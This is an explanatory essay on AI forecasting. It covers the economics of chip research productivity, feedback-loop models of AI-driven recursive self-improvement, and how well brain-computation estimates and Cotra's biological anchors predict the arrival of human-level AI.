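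In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. For Moore's law, they took the growth rate to be a steady 35% a year, or one doubling every two years. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of about 40 makers of chips and chipmaking equipment and divided it by the wage of a skilled worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not the number actually employed.

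By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) repeat the finding that sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

Yet chip research has been unusually productive. Over those 43 years the transistor count doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-millionfold increase, while research effort doubled about four times. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues, with slightly different figures, that it is not surprising that doubling chip density takes 25 times as many researchers now that chips are 32 million times as dense as they once were.

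Bloom and colleagues describe the growing difficulty with an equation:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For the technology to keep growing at the same rate, effort must grow β times as fast. In chips, effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore raises the effort needed for the next one by only 15%.

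For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, which means that each doubling of productivity makes the next about ten times as hard. Returns to research diminish much more slowly for chips. Productivity in chip research fell so fast because companies expanded that research so quickly.

The implications of such data for growth in general are somewhat disputed. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post, cites Aghion and colleagues, who point out that entrepreneurs can switch from a product that has become hard to improve to a new one with more room to improve. In computing, the new product could be a successor to the silicon transistor. Progress might then be easier than silicon's record suggests, but a new transistor would take about ten years to reach ordinary chips.

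### When the loop accelerates

The same equation shows what happens if AI takes over the research. Let A now stand for computing power per dollar, and suppose for the moment that β is the same as for transistor counts.

1. AI systems do all the research on a fixed budget. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A.
2. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β) × A, or A^(1−β).
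3. If β is less than 1, growth speeds up as chips improve. If β is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if β is greater than 1, it slows down.

The loop accelerates if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles the quality of the chips. Historically, each doubling of effort has produced about five doublings of quality, which is well above that threshold.

If β is 0.2, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes 14 months and the third takes eight. The equation reaches infinity after 4.7 years. Kurzweil rejected this case, in which a equals 1.8. His basic model corresponds to a β of 1, exactly on the border. No real technology could follow the equation to infinity, but the calculation suggests that diminishing returns alone would not stop the loop.

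Even automating all the research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if machines could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion might not follow, because further progress could become harder more quickly than the machines improve. If β were the same as for the whole American economy, even fully automated research would slow down.

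The loop can also start before AI does all the work. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, while human researchers and laboratories stay the same, multiplies total research effort by 2^θ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(θ−β), and the loop accelerates if θ is greater than β. At the historical β of 0.2, θ would only have to exceed 0.2, meaning that AI accounts for more than a fifth of the effort in this sense. Engineers have designed chips on computers for decades without this acceleration, so the computers' share was probably well below a fifth.

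The threshold may be higher in future. In Imec's roadmap, logic density doubles every seven years, or grows by about 10% a year. If research effort keeps growing at its historical 6.8% a year, the implied β is about 0.7, and AI would have to account for more than two-thirds of the effort. This rough calculation covers only transistor density and omits the gains in computing power per dollar that come from better design. But it suggests that the historical return of five doublings is too optimistic for the 2030s.

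### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues divide the process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI programs. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials. The returns in the table are the number of times output doubles each time input doubles.

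| Loop | Delay in each round | Return | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months | about 5, less for thinking alone | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years | 1 or slightly more | about 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

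Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate their own training data. Chip technology is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies other than the AI companies. They expect chip production to come last because it needs capable robots.

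The slowest loop is also the one they consider most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in the robots themselves would raise the return above one. Scarce raw materials could lower it again, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Their estimates of the room for progress are very rough. For software, they suppose that training the first AI as good as the best human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would be a 10⁵-fold improvement, and they guess that another 10⁷-fold is possible. For chip technology, they expect about a hundredfold gain from present methods, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 207-fold for energy efficiency. The rest of the millionfold gain would require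 chips that approach Landauer's limit.

Only the two hardware loops can directly change the date when hardware matches the brain. Better software might reduce the hardware a brain-like program needs, or provide chip companies with more AI researchers, but it does not add FLOP/s to a chip.

Kurzweil's milestone for 2045 is a year's production of 10³⁵ calculations per second. AI chips sold in 2025 totaled about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. If both hardware loops reached their estimated limits on Earth, yearly production would rise 10¹¹-fold to about 1.5 × 10³³ FLOP/s, a seventieth of Kurzweil's figure. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 70, but his date would still require both loops to come close to their physical limits within 20 years.

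Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only after AI has automated all three loops, starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down, and hardware accelerates later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before progress can stall. The gradual scenario would hardly affect crossing dates in the early 2030s, while the rapid one could bring forward any date still years away.

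### Experiments, factories and bottlenecks

The main objection to these models is that thinking is only part of research. Even if an AI could invent a better chip instantly, manufacturing it would still take about half a year. If each generation were 30% better than the last, computing power could double at most every 16 months. For progress to accelerate further, AI would have to find bigger improvements each time or speed up manufacturing.

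A bottleneck can also stop a loop after a promising start. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the system's overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the costs start out equal and AI makes one process ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Improving that process alone can never raise the total gain above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Chips have the same problem when designers speed up the arithmetic but not the memory.

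Some improvements are also much easier for AI to test than others. Cunningham and Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), expect AI agents to do well at improving prompts, because new prompts are cheap to test. They expect agents to struggle with the main stage of training a model, where testing a change takes a long, expensive run. By the same reasoning, agents should improve arithmetic circuits, which software can check quickly, long before they improve transistors, which a fab has to make before they can be tested.

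Even with plenty of AI researchers, software research may run short of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If every new AI researcher needs more experiments, a million of them would be competing for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether research labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Doubling research within a single year could also lead people to duplicate one another's work, as Bloom and colleagues mention.

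Davidson and colleagues reply that AI would work on the quickest improvements first and then use that progress to shorten the slower steps. They also argue that the slowest research, such as basic materials science, contributes less to chip progress than chip design and ASML's work on its machines. Their reply is reasonable for chip design but less convincing for new transistors, which depend on physical trials.

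If better AI earns more revenue, companies could also relieve some bottlenecks by buying more chips, laboratories and fabs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological ones. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as automation spreads quickly enough. The two sides' main disagreement is whether it will. AI already does a good deal of the thinking, but it is unclear how soon it could take over experiments and factory work as well.

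Politics could also slow progress. The probabilities in the table don't account for regulation or conflict. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Is any loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI is enough to keep its own progress accelerating, without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. For software, they calculate how close AI is to that point:

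1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. One doubling of effort therefore yields about one doubling of efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency makes AI models more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, it adds about 4.5 points.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort. That works out at about 15% more effort for each point.

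The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, or only 2% to 4% a point.

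The conclusion is sensitive to the first step, though. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

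The software loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which its newer model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI already speeds up the company's work, but AI able to develop its own successor is "not there yet" and "not inevitable".

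No comparable estimate exists for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research to future work. To illustrate a weak loop, suppose an AI tool makes every chip 10% better and θ is 0.1, meaning that AI accounts for a tenth of the research effort. The same budget then pays for 10% more AI researchers, which raises total effort by about 1%. At the historical return of five, that eventually improves chips by another 5%, which leads to a further 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% over several decades. At a two-year doubling time, the tool and the loop together would bring the crossing date forward by at most about six months, compared with three months for the tool alone.

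## Does the date of matching hardware tell us when human-level AI arrives?

The date when hardware matches the brain does not determine when human-level AI arrives, because someone must also create the program, which today means training it. Forecasts based on training are more informative, though the best-known one was wrong about how quickly software would improve.

### The inference and its premises

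The argument from hardware to AI needs five premises:

1. A computer can in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can.
2. Some amount of computing, such as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is enough to do it.
3. Hardware of the chosen kind reaches that amount in a particular year.
4. By then, somebody has a program that uses the hardware at least as efficiently as the brain uses its own.
5. Nobody succeeds much earlier by running better software on weaker hardware.

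If all five premises hold, human-level AI arrives in about that year. Brain estimates and hardware trends support only premises 2 and 3. They are not evidence that the software will arrive at the same time as the hardware.

Moravec argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and Carlsmith quotes him calling computer power "the pacing factor for AI". His main evidence was a 30-year pause in the growth of the computer power available to AI programs. He estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs still ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Chess programs had access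 to the largest computers throughout, and they improved steadily until one beat the world champion.

This is good evidence that weak hardware held AI back, but AI's poor results also limited the hardware researchers had. Moravec says funders lost interest partly because the first reasoning and translation programs performed poorly, and researchers then had to make do with old machines. Hardware was also not the only reason chess programs improved, since he credits a "handful of good ideas" along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the programs could examine.

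### Trading software against hardware

AI Impacts defines human-level software as software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any human behaviour. Better hardware can make up for less efficient software, and vice versa, so human-level AI does not require both to reach the human level. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and computing power doubles every two years. A program a tenth as efficient as the brain would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would arrive almost seven years after hardware matches the brain. A program ten times as efficient as the brain would need only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and could arrive almost seven years before hardware matches the brain.

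The two dates should therefore nearly coincide only if hardware matters much more than software. AI Impacts pointed out in 2017 that if so, human-level AI might already have been due, and took its absence as some evidence that hardware matters less than that. The evidence is stronger now because, by Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware that costs no more than a person's wages had passed the brain's computing power by 2016, and ten years later no AI can do everything a person can.

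### Why training matters more than running

Machine learning makes the software problem partly a hardware problem. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers, its parameters, over a huge number of trial runs. This turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, but it takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

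A person's learning gives a simple yardstick for the cost of training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 30. (FLOP without "/s" is a total number of operations, not a speed.) Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives 10²² to 10²⁶.

Training a leading AI model already takes more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a leading model in 2026,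 or 600 human lifetimes at the central estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP each. The largest data centre, Colossus 2, could do one lifetime's computation in about half an hour if it ran at 40% of its peak speed.

So AI systems have used more computation than a human learner, yet they still lack some human abilities. One explanation is that they learn less from each example. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Another explanation is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so the computation of a single lifetime would leave out most of the training.

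Hardware for running a program is also less of a constraint once there is enough hardware to train it. A machine that does 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months sustains about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the trained program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same machine can run about 80,000 copies of it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on training instead of running. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she associates with a jump in the world's economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Her main method works like this:

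1. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and assume that an AI model would need ten times as much because its design is less efficient.
2. Estimate the number of parameters from the ratio found in existing neural networks. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
3. Estimate how many examples are needed to train that many parameters.
4. Multiply by the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to judge whether a change has improved the model.

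training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Another comment on Cotra's 2022 update gives the report's median as 22 trillion examples. If each lasts 32 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 2.2 × 10¹³ examples, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a model has to learn skills whose results show only after months or years, such as mastering a new field, the total rises to about 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra called the horizon, the length of each example, her largest source of uncertainty.

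She combined three versions of this calculation with three other comparisons from biology. The requirements assume the training methods of 2020.

| Comparison | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, raised a thousandfold | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, hours to days per example | between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
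| Brain-sized network, months to years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³, by the same formula | 10% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

She gave the lifetime comparison little weight because, she argued, if a few thousand times the computation used for AlphaStar could transform the economy, some rich company would probably have paid for it already. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of roughly $1 million.

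Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend and how much training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### How the forecast looks now

Cotra's hardware assumptions have held up much better than her software assumption. Alexander draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, and assumed slower progress for harder tasks. Alexander cites later research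 that found faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on her estimate of efficiency gains than on any other input.

Together, these trends should have made training 3.6 times as effective each year, but it actually became 10.7 times as effective. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, training would reach her 10³¹ in about 2034 and 10³⁸ in about 2046 at the expected rate, or in about 2028 and 2034 at the actual rate. The actual rate probably cannot last that long, because it depends on spending and power use that are already growing very quickly.

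Colossus 2 shows how much software matters. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would take about 530 years to do 10³¹ FLOP. If training methods really have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, it could now get the same result with less computation, in about nine months.

Cotra has shortened her forecast several times. Her median had moved to 2040 by 2022, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had come to think AI would not need to automate all of science at first, because automating most AI research would soon lead to the rest. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed. At her expected rate of progress, correcting this error moves the date by less than two years.

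In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A month later, the estimated task length at which a new model succeeded half the time was already about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

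Alexander's claim that the original forecast is about twenty years too late is premature, because transformative AI has not arrived and only the forecast's inputs can be checked so far. Putting Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves its date from 2043 to 2030, but that result still relies on the biological comparisons, which nobody has tested. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

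Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate the required computation. The model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets it from the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers can measure this, though success at programming tasks may be a poor guide to other work. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's method but defends using its results as rough limits on when human-level AI will arrive. Crossing dates also seem best used as rough limits.

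### What the systems of 2026 show

AI abilities have developed very unevenly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems that complete huge programming jobs when a computer can easily check the result and the work needs few new ideas. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI that still struggles to run a business. Cotra thinks AI remains worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that models trained to reason became much better at mathematics and code but still could not book a flight, although many people thought newer agents were starting to close that gap.

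These systems run on hardware that has passed some estimates of the brain's computing power, including Carlsmith's central one, but not the highest. Their remaining failures could mean that the brain does more computing than Carlsmith estimates, or that the hardware is sufficient but the training is inadequate. Their successes do not show which explanation is right, because a program can beat people at one task with far less computing than a whole brain does, as Deep Blue did at chess.

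The record is evidence against treating the date when hardware matches the brain as the date of human-level AI, at least for anyone who accepts a low estimate of the brain's computing power. It also casts doubt on the idea that human-level AI will arrive on a single date. Moravec compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. AI can transform some jobs through mathematics and programming long before it can do all the others.

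### The circularity in the chip-design argument

If AI speeds up chip design, the hardware for human-level AI might arrive sooner. But to speed up chip research several times over, an AI would have to choose promising problems, invent new kinds of improvement and learn from experiments. An AI that could do all this might already be near or above human level. In that case, by the time AI brought forward the date when hardware matches the brain, that date would no longer be of much use for forecasting human-level AI.

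The timing makes this worry more serious. Redwood Research puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If that happened, AI could improve its own software within months, while a new generation of chip manufacturing technology takes about three years.

Narrow tools can improve chips without any general ability. Moravec reports that as computers took over more design steps in the 1980s, the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months. The design software of that decade was far from human-level AI. Today's placement programs and circuit optimisers are just as specialised, and their gains are small, equal to months of ordinary progress.

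Between these extremes, AI might double the pace of design from 2030, which could move a forecast of 2045 to 2040. That might not require human-level AI. Current systems are strongest at work that software can check, which includes much of chip design, and an agent could become excellent at this work while remaining poor at running a business. The circularity is therefore a good objection to forecasts in which AI brings the date forward by decades, but a weak objection to forecasts in which it saves a few years.

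Hardware would still matter after human-level AI arrived, because its price would determine how many people could afford to use the AI. If a human-level program needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the hardware would cost about $75 an hour at late-2025 prices. At that price, the program could compete with a well-paid engineer, but the hardware would need to become about ten times cheaper for the program to compete with someone who earns $7.50 an hour.
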